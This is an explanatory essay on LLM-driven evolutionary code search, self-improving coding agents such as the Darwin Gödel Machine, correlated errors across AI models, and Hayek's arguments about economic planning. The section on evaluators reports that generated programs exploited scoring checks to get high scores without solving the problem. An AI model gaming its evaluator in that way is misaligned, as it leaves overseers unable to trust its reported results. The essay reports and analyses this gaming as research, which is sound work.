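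The variation is only partly blind. Because an LLM was trained on a vast amount of code and mathematics, its edits are far more likely to help than random changes to the text. But it can't reliably predict which edits will work, so the system needs an evaluator.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch established this method in 2023, and the company's AlphaEvolve extended it in 2025 by evolving whole program files instead of single functions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counted four mathematical problems on which FunSearch had succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve, which had also helped with matrix multiplication and some practical problems at Google. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. *AlphaEvolve*, the paper that introduced the system, reports a method that takes 48 and works even for complex numbers. Google DeepMind (2025)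 also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

AlphaEvolve's designers borrowed two techniques for keeping a population varied. An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs into niches by some trait other than their score and keeps the best program in each niche. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. Suppose the best long program for packing circles scores 2.62 and the best short one scores 2.50. MAP-Elites keeps the short program and drops a second long program that scores 2.60, because the short one might lead to something the long ones can't. Novelty search also preserves variety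 but ignores the score.

AlphaEvolve's developers tested the parts of their system by removing them one at a time. Results got worse when they gave the LLM the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes, when they removed background information from the prompts, and when they used only a small LLM. The first result is good evidence that keeping successful programs helps, but a search that kept only its single best program would also build on earlier successes. Finding out whether the other stored programs matter requires comparing the full population with that simpler search.

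### Replacing proofs with tests

Some systems apply the loop to their own code. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very different way for a program to improve itself, called the Gödel machine. It would rewrite its code only when it could prove mathematically that the change would increase its expected utility, meaning how well it could expect to do by its stated objective (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This is purely deliberate optimization. The machine would need no population of variants because it would adopt only changes it already knew were improvements.

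In practice, hardly any useful change comes with such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it seems bound to help. A proof would also depend on the machine's assumptions about the world, so it could be as misleading as a simulation based on a wrong model.

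Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead of proving that it will help. It starts with one coding agent, made up of an LLM, instructions, and tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive. A second LLM reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, and the new agent takes a coding test. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

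The system chooses parents at random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and few offspring. If an agent solves a fraction *a* of its test tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the worse agent as a parent. Every agent with less than a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

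After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without some of the system's parts, and also ran it on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
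| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did very badly, but it represents a simple search poorly because it replaces each agent with the next one even when the next one is worse, so a single bad edit can spoil all the later ones. On SWE-bench, the full system scored 27 points higher than this version, and editing the best agent so far recovers 16.7 of those points. The remaining 10.3 points better measure what the system gained by sometimes branching from other agents.

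The history of the winning agent shows how this could happen. Its ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents. A system that always edited the best agent would not have chosen either of them to edit, so it would not have reached the winning agent through them. Lehman and Stanley designed their deceptive maze to create the same situation.

The evidence for the archive is weaker than it looks in the table. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on 60 or fewer SWE-bench tasks, and the most promising on 200. When many agents take a small test, luck is likely to inflate the best score. If 80 agents each took a 50-task test and had a 30% chance of solving any task, at least one would score 44% or more nearly nine times in ten. On Polyglot, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% on the 50-task test to 30.7% on the full benchmark, though this was still more than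 twice the original agent's 14.2%.

The comparison also favored the full system because its runs cost more. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. It would have been fairer to run the cheaper versions twice and keep the better result. The full system's score on Polyglot was probably not a fluke, though, since three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

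LLMs have probably seen some of SWE-bench in training, and the LLM that suggested improvements could also read the hidden tests for the task an agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that the agents had memorized answers. Their best evidence that the improvement was real is that a newer LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks inside the evolved agent, compared with 19.0% inside the original. The agent that evolved on Polyglot helped other LLMs less, raising the scores of two Claude models by less than 1.5 points each.

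The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same LLM throughout, and its agents could not change the human-written rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. So the experiment can't show whether a system free to redesign its own search would keep a population.

### Judging and sharing between branches

Later systems changed how the population was used. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and others introduced in 2025, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the agent's own score may be a poor guide to this. Its archive therefore provides evidence about which lineages are worth continuing, as well as variants to reuse.

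In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent learns only from its own line of descent, so a useful tool that appears in one branch never reaches the others. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) address this with a system that picks two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from the rest. The parents see each other's code changes, failures and test results before producing two new agents.

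Weng and colleagues compared this with a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced one agent at a time but ran for twice as many iterations, so the number of agents was similar. Sharing raised the best score from 56.7% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 68.3% to 88.3% on Polyglot.

These results seem to conflict with Brackbill and Centola's experiment, in which groups that shared less found better solutions, but the two studies involved different kinds of sharing. Brackbill and Centola's participants escaped dead ends by copying one another's whole solutions, which made the groups more alike. Weng's agents shared records of what they had tried, and each then changed its own code, so an agent could learn from another's failure without adopting its design.

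### Simple searches on the same budget

Few people can afford to repeat the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Researchers have tested the need for a population more thoroughly on systems that evolve programs for mathematical problems, where evaluating a program takes little compute.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that evolves a population. The simplest was to ask an LLM for a solution from scratch, over and over, and keep the best. The other was to ask for a batch of programs, show the LLM a random few of those that ran successfully, ask for another batch, and so on. Neither method favoured high-scoring programs until the end, when it picked a winner. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Four of the nine show how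 much the results varied:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | From scratch | Building on random earlier programs | AlphaEvolve, probably on a much larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
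| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Asking for programs from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and building on random earlier programs did so on six. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have decided some of the close results. The experiment is good evidence that a sophisticated population adds little on a small budget, but weaker evidence about large budgets, where a search has time to exhaust the obvious ideas. AlphaEvolve's 593-ball result suggests that a longer search, more expert guidance or both can make a big difference.

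Some of the gains attributed to populations in earlier comparisons may have come from better instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints from experts, such as placing circles at the corners and using certain optimization software. ShinkaEvolve found the best previously reported packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt.

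Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search. For the uncertainty inequality, researchers try to lower a bound. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every method in the experiment lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions more easily, and all the methods, including the simple ones, reached 0.3482. This improvement was about twenty times as large as the one from search alone. If that answer lay outside the functions that the evaluator accepted under the old formulation, no population of programs could have found it.

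*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared three systems that all keep populations, so its results can't show whether any of them needs one. Its own system, which divides the population into islands, beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

### Keeping only the best program

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison directly in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. A harness is the software around an LLM that controls which earlier programs the LLM sees and what happens to the results. The researchers started with a baseline greedy search, which always edits the best program found so far, and added features one at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve. They rebuilt a second system, which treats the search as a tree, in the same way. They tested 30 harnesses on all 12 combinations of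 four LLMs and three mathematical problems, generating more than 3.1 million LLM outputs.

No harness was significantly better than the greedy search overall. The most promising one edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. It beat the greedy search on at least seven of the 12 combinations in 91% of resamplings of the results. The chance of such a strong result without any real advantage was about 2%, but testing 30 harnesses made it more likely that at least one would do this well by luck. After correcting for this, the difference was far from significant. The full version of OpenEvolve came last, winning a majority of combinations in only 3% of resamplings.

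Gupta and colleagues ran each harness five times per combination, so they could have missed a moderate advantage, and some of the LLMs were small. Several harnesses did help on particular problems with particular LLMs, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, September 2026) describes a greedy method that keeps no archive and does nothing to encourage variety. In each round, an LLM proposes either 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far. If any edit is at least as good as that program, the best edit becomes the starting point for the next round. On circle packing, the method set a record among published results in under five hours, though it beat the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it slightly beat AlphaEvolve but not the best published result.

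On the problem about sums and differences of sets, it reached its best score, 1.1095, in the second round. Every method that Beck and colleagues tried on this problem had the same top score. In Gideoni's experiment, which used different LLMs, ShinkaEvolve had also reached 1.1095, while asking from scratch reached 1.1237. The score of 1.1095 looks like a local peak that traps searches with and without a population. Starting again somewhere else may have been more useful than either hill-climbing or a varied archive, although the difference between the LLMs could also explain the higher score.

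Greedy search gets stuck less often than the theory of fitness landscapes might suggest, probably in part because an LLM can change many parts of a program at once. In Kauffman's model with ten parts that all depend on each other, a search that changes one part at a time faces an average of about 93 local peaks. If it can change either one or two parts at a time, it has 55 neighbours to choose from instead of 10, and the average falls to about 18. An LLM that can predict how the parts interact can do better still by choosing which ones to change together. As LLMs improve, a search may therefore depend less on inferior programs to get past dead ends.

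Greedy search still relies on variation. Beck and colleagues' method discards nearly all of its 512 edits in every round, and Gupta and colleagues judged every harness by the best of five separate runs. The experiments remove the store of inferior ancestors but keep many parallel attempts.

### Variety at the start

A population of variants doesn't necessarily stay varied. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, measured how similar successive solutions were in 12 simple harnesses on five tasks. As a search went on, the new solutions became more alike, a problem known as mode collapse. The researchers suspected that the LLM was imitating the earlier solutions in its prompt. When they asked it many times, in parallel, to improve the same starting solution, the results were more varied.

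More variety did not reliably lead to better results. Sakarvadia and colleagues rejected new solutions that were too similar to stored ones, which made the populations more varied but rarely raised the best score. Three systems designed to encourage variety, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, produced more varied solutions than the simple harnesses but did not consistently find better ones. Variety helps only if some of the different candidates are good, and a rule that rejects similar programs may reject small improvements to the best one.

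Variety helped by providing a good start, and it was needed only for a time, as it was for Zollman's doctors. Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on parallel attempts until these stopped producing much improvement, then gave the best one to an ordinary harness to refine. With the same total budget, this did better than using only parallel attempts or only refinement, and it improved the results of the three well-known systems by 2% to 21%.

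Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. A run's score at the halfway point was a good guide to its final score, so they tried starting several harnesses and stopping the weak ones early. Every strategy in this table uses as much computing as five complete runs:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen harness, run five times | 82.49% |
| Greedy search, run five times | 84.35% |
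| Five randomly chosen harnesses, run once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve runs, cut to five, then two, then one | 85.75% |

The best strategy stopped the weaker runs 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. It gained only 1.4 points over repeated greedy search, but nobody had to know in advance which harness suited the problem. Nelson recommended the same approach for Air Force prototypes. It works less well when good ideas are slow to show results. Scores taken only 10% of the way through were a weak guide to which runs would end well, and on some problems they were no guide at all.

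### Where the effort goes

If most of a population is unnecessary, the records of searches should contain a lot of wasted work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 121 runs of four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Each run lasted 100 iterations, but the winning program typically had only four to six ancestors, so most iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

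This is less wasteful than it sounds, because nobody knew beforehand which branch would win, and any search by trial leaves failures behind. A better sign of waste is that about 30% of the lines of code the LLMs added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Some of these must have been sensible reversals of bad edits, but the systems were probably also repeating old experiments. Even with an archive of past programs, an LLM may have no record of why it abandoned them.

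Pelleriti and colleagues also sorted the edits into nine types. The most common was tuning, in which the LLM adjusts a program's numbers without changing its method. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency, or the use of outside software, were more likely to raise the score. A system that spends most of its edits on tuning is using an expensive LLM for work that an ordinary numerical optimizer can do.

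A system could avoid some of this waste by letting the LLM decide what to do next. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a system. An AI agent plans the search, runs its own experiments and records every idea and program in a database. Because people don't fix the rule for choosing parents in advance, the agent can query the database for the best program for each idea, which amounts to MAP-Elites, or follow a completely different strategy.

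Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that AgentDiscover matched or beat every rival using the same LLM on eleven mathematical and computing tasks, at lower cost. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against human competitors. These are the developers' own comparisons. Because AgentDiscover differs from its rivals in several ways, they also can't show how much the agent's freedom to plan contributed.

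The design keeps two features of evolutionary search. The database is an archive, although the agent chooses what to consult instead of sampling by a fixed rule. The system also occasionally replaces the agent with a fresh copy that can read the database but doesn't inherit its predecessor's reasoning. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did this partly to save money and partly because an agent tends to stick to its earlier reasoning and stop making progress. Even a search run by one planner may therefore benefit from a fresh look at the same evidence.

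### When no program can keep the score

All these searches depend on an evaluator, and an LLM that produces thousands of candidates will sometimes produce one that scores well without solving the problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier research allowed this, and corrected them. Beck and colleagues also had to add checks after programs exploited their evaluator. A greedy search is particularly vulnerable because a program with a false high score becomes the parent of every later candidate.

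An evaluator can also mislead a search without any such trick. The programming contests in Pelleriti's study had public tests, which guided the search, and private ones, which decided the real result. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610. For two of the four systems, better public scores came with worse private results on at least 30% of the problems.

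Gideoni and colleagues saw a related failure when automated searches designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions. Each search chose a procedure that had been lucky in a few noisy tests. On new questions, all the chosen procedures did worse than asking an LLM several times and taking the most common answer. Testing a few candidates more carefully would have helped. Adding more candidates would have made the problem worse, because luck would have inflated the winner's score even more.

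Someone also has to build the evaluator, which can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They were doing their own trial and error, using AlphaEvolve's searches as the trials, and often discovered what they wanted only after seeing the early results. In Gabora's terms, the standard of judgment was changing along with the candidates.

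Some goals, such as finding an interesting theory or a worthwhile question, have no automatic test. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could invent and modify its own rules for solving problems. But according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Modern LLMs can write far better candidates than Eurisko could, but something still has to determine which candidates are good.

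If people have to judge the results, a large population takes a very long time to evaluate. A computer that takes one second per program can score 1,600 programs in under half an hour, but an expert who needs 30 minutes for each would take 800 hours. She would want the LLM to send her only a few good candidates, so the search would rely more on the LLM's foresight and less on selection.

But she would also have more reason to keep several candidates instead of only her favourite, because her judgement may be wrong and discarding every alternative would make the mistake permanent. Discarding a worse candidate loses little in a problem like circle packing, where the score is exact. She could easily get more opinions by asking other LLMs to review the candidates, but their reviews would add little if they miss the same flaws as the LLM that wrote them.

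## Do many copies of an AI model search independently?

A thousand reviews from one AI model are less independent than reviews from a thousand people. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to text. Because these weights come from the same training data, the copies also have the same habits of judgement. If two copies get the same question, their answers differ only because the software chooses each word partly at random. Copies diverge more if they get different instructions or see different results, but they still interpret what they see in the same way.

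Copies can be alike in the ideas they propose and in the mistakes they make when judging ideas. Shared mistakes are usually harder to overcome. If copies keep proposing the same thing, generating more proposals will sometimes produce a new idea. But if the copies that judge the proposals all fail to see the new idea's value, they will reject it every time.

If ten reviewers each have an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, the chance that at least one supports it is 89% when they judge independently, but only 20% when they are copies that always agree.

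### Similar ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave exactly the same motto when asked for one for a page about success and wealth.

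Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

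People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might repeat themselves as much as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to compare with the models' answers, but suspected that AI had written most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, which suggests that the models do repeat themselves more.

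When copies of a model start with nearly the same query, they can all fail to find the answer. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of a model in parallel, each searching documents for up to eight rounds to answer a question. When the question was about the number of a NASA award, all four copies put every detail into almost the same first query, found the same wrong number in another paper, and used up their remaining rounds without finding the right one.

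When all four copies failed a question, their first queries tended to be similar. The difficulty of the question might have caused both the failures and the similarity, so the researchers also changed the queries. They had the model list 16 possible first queries at once, picked the four with the least wording in common, and gave one to each copy. The share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly rose by 5 to 7 percentage points for four of the five models tested, and by 2.8 points for the smallest. Making the later queries more varied too brought no further gain.

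### Shared mistakes

Different AI models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

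Random picking is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Sometimes an answer marked wrong is also correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But such questions were rare among the 160 that every model got wrong.

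Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

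n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

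### Are rival developers' models more independent?

Models from different developers usually share slightly fewer errors than models from the same developer, but their errors are far from independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on academic tests. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses.

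| Comparison | Correlation of errors, same family | Correlation of errors, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading commercial models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

More capable models also seem to make more correlated errors. In Kim's data, more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. Together, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. On the same test, the error correlation among five smaller, openly available models was 0.20.

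The stronger models were still far less likely to be wrong together. They were right about 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller ones. From these figures, two of the stronger models would both be wrong about 5% of the time, and two of the smaller ones about 16%. A higher correlation means that a second model catches a smaller share of the first one's errors, but there can still be fewer errors overall.

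Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 families, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or about 5%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The rate predicted from the models' pairwise correlations was only about 2%, so the average correlation can understate how often a whole group fails on the same problem.

### How a better judge can make everyone worse off

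Each firm may have good reason to use the most accurate evaluation method available, even if all firms would do better by using different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a model of two firms, each hiring one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can rely on its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or on a more accurate algorithm that would give both firms the same ranking.

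Suppose there is one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. Each firm's recruiters have a 30% chance of ranking the outstanding candidate last, and the algorithm has a 15% chance.

| Who ranks the candidates | Chance that either firm hires her | Chance for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both firms | 91% | 45.5% |
| The algorithm at one firm, recruiters at the other | 95.5% | 55.25% with the algorithm, 40.25% with recruiters |
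| The algorithm at both firms | 85% | 42.5% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both do worse than if they had kept their recruiters. Two independent sets of recruiters both overlook the candidate only 9% of the time, but a mistake by the algorithm misleads both firms at once. If the algorithm overlooked her less than 9% of the time, the firms would be better off sharing it.

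Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Some plausible models of ranking don't meet both conditions, and in one standard model it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking.

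The losses may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, sharing the algorithm lowered the total value of the hires by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, by about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studied. The loss could be larger in research, where a few ideas earn most of the money and missing one is expensive.

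Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose their quarter at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many suitable applicants the models missed.

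### What makes copies differ?

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Murali's copies found more answers at higher temperatures, but never as many as with deliberately varied first queries. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p, a method of choosing words meant to increase variety, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there was never good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence against other remedies.

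Varying the prompt does more to diversify ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. Among the answers that could be classified, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

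Neither remedy does much to reduce shared mistakes. Kohli tried three prompts and two temperatures, and the nine judges were still worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes. This makes sense if the mistakes come from what the models have learned, because a new prompt can change what a model attends to but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

Training models separately makes them slightly more independent if they start from the same base model. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one base model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only 0.11 of a vote to the panel.

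Adding weaker models can help more. When Hossain and colleagues added the five smaller models to six leading ones, the panel's worth rose from 1.9 to 3.8 votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, of response safety, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The weaker models made different errors, which helped where the leading models were unreliable.

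Training models on different data might make them differ more, but the effect is hard to isolate because developers keep their training details secret. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rival models may resemble one another because they share data sources or have learned from text that other models wrote. New experimental results would be a more promising source of difference, since no model could have learned them from existing text.

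A developer can't reliably choose independent judges by picking models whose answers look different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions with their mistakes on ten other tests. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared almost as many mistakes as pairs whose answers differed least. Tieman and Markou predicted shared mistakes better by compressing two models' answers together, as in a zip file, to measure how many text patterns they had in common. After a correction for chance, pairs with the fewest common patterns shared mistakes at about half the rate of pairs with the most. This is only an association, so making a model write differently might not change its mistakes.

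### Human experts and deliberate variety

Human experts share assumptions too. The geophysicists who rejected continental drift did so for the same reasons, and the breeders who gave up inbreeding corn relied on the same test. Kohli's figures for human judges ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same three sets of questions. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

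In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT appeared closely resembled those of the models across five topics, though five topics are too few to be sure. The models may have learned these biases from human writing.

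An agent that knows its copies are alike can deliberately make them search differently, which a crowd of people who all trust the same textbook may never do. Murali's method is a simple example that needed no rivals or extra training. Making the copies judge differently is harder, because the agent doesn't know which of its beliefs are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes the judges share, but no such answers exist for an invention that hasn't been tried.

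The agent could instead test any idea that at least one reviewer approves. With ten independent reviewers, each of whom wrongly approves 5% of bad ideas, it would test about 40% of the bad ideas. With ten identical reviewers, it would test only 5% of them, but it would still miss any good idea that they all reject. To find such an idea, the agent, like the engineer with the faulty simulator, would have to test some proposals that every copy predicts will fail.

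## Does enough computing power answer Hayek's case for competition?

Early socialists hoped that one planner could run a whole economy without rival firms. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that the planner would be unable to calculate. He imagined a state that owns every factory and gives citizens coupons for consumer goods. A beer drinker could swap her soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer, so beer would have a price. But nobody would buy or sell machines, so planners would have no prices they could use to work out whether a product was worth the machine time it took.

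The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find those prices by trial and error. If factories asked for 120 tonnes of steel and the mills had made only 100, the planning board would raise the price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. In the 1960s, Lange, who thought of the market as an old-fashioned computer, wrote that an electronic one could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second.

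Friedrich Hayek made several objections to planning that people often treat as one. Faster computers address only his doubt that anyone could solve the many equations planning requires. They don't address his arguments that the planner would lack knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that competition reveals facts nobody knows beforehand.

### Too many equations

In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet official Yuri Maltsev repeats a Soviet economist's joke that a fully balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. Maltsev also reports that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. Solving 22 million linear equations by the standard method takes about 7 × 10²¹ steps, or about two hours on the fastest computers, which can now do 10¹⁸ steps a second. Setting a separate price for each product in each of 100 towns would multiply the time by a million,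 to more than 200 years. Shortcuts can greatly reduce this time because most products need only a few others as inputs, but real costs seldom fit linear equations.

To refute this objection, someone would have to solve a realistic set of equations quickly enough to use the answers. That now looks possible for routine production.

The solution would also give machines a value without anyone trading them. Suppose a machine runs for 100 hours a week. A stove takes five hours and is worth $40 to customers, who want only 12 a week. A wheelbarrow takes two hours and is worth $10. The best plan is to make 12 stoves and 20 wheelbarrows. An extra hour would yield half a wheelbarrow, so an hour of machine time is worth $5. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, insists that Mises meant calculation under socialism was literally impossible, not just inefficient. The example counts against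 that strict claim, but only because the planner already knows what the machine can do and what customers want.

### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the facts about an economy. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship sailing half empty. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people respond to events they know nothing about. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin.

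But scattered information doesn't always prevent central calculation. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) cites elections and auctions, in which many people hold the information but one official works out the result. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a machine at $500 can't do better than to bid $500, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. The auctioneer learns what the machine is worth to her, though not how she plans to use it.

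Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because people can't fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of driving a car, which nobody can learn just from the theory of how cars work. Cars now drive themselves, so a machine can sometimes acquire a skill that its human teachers can't explain.

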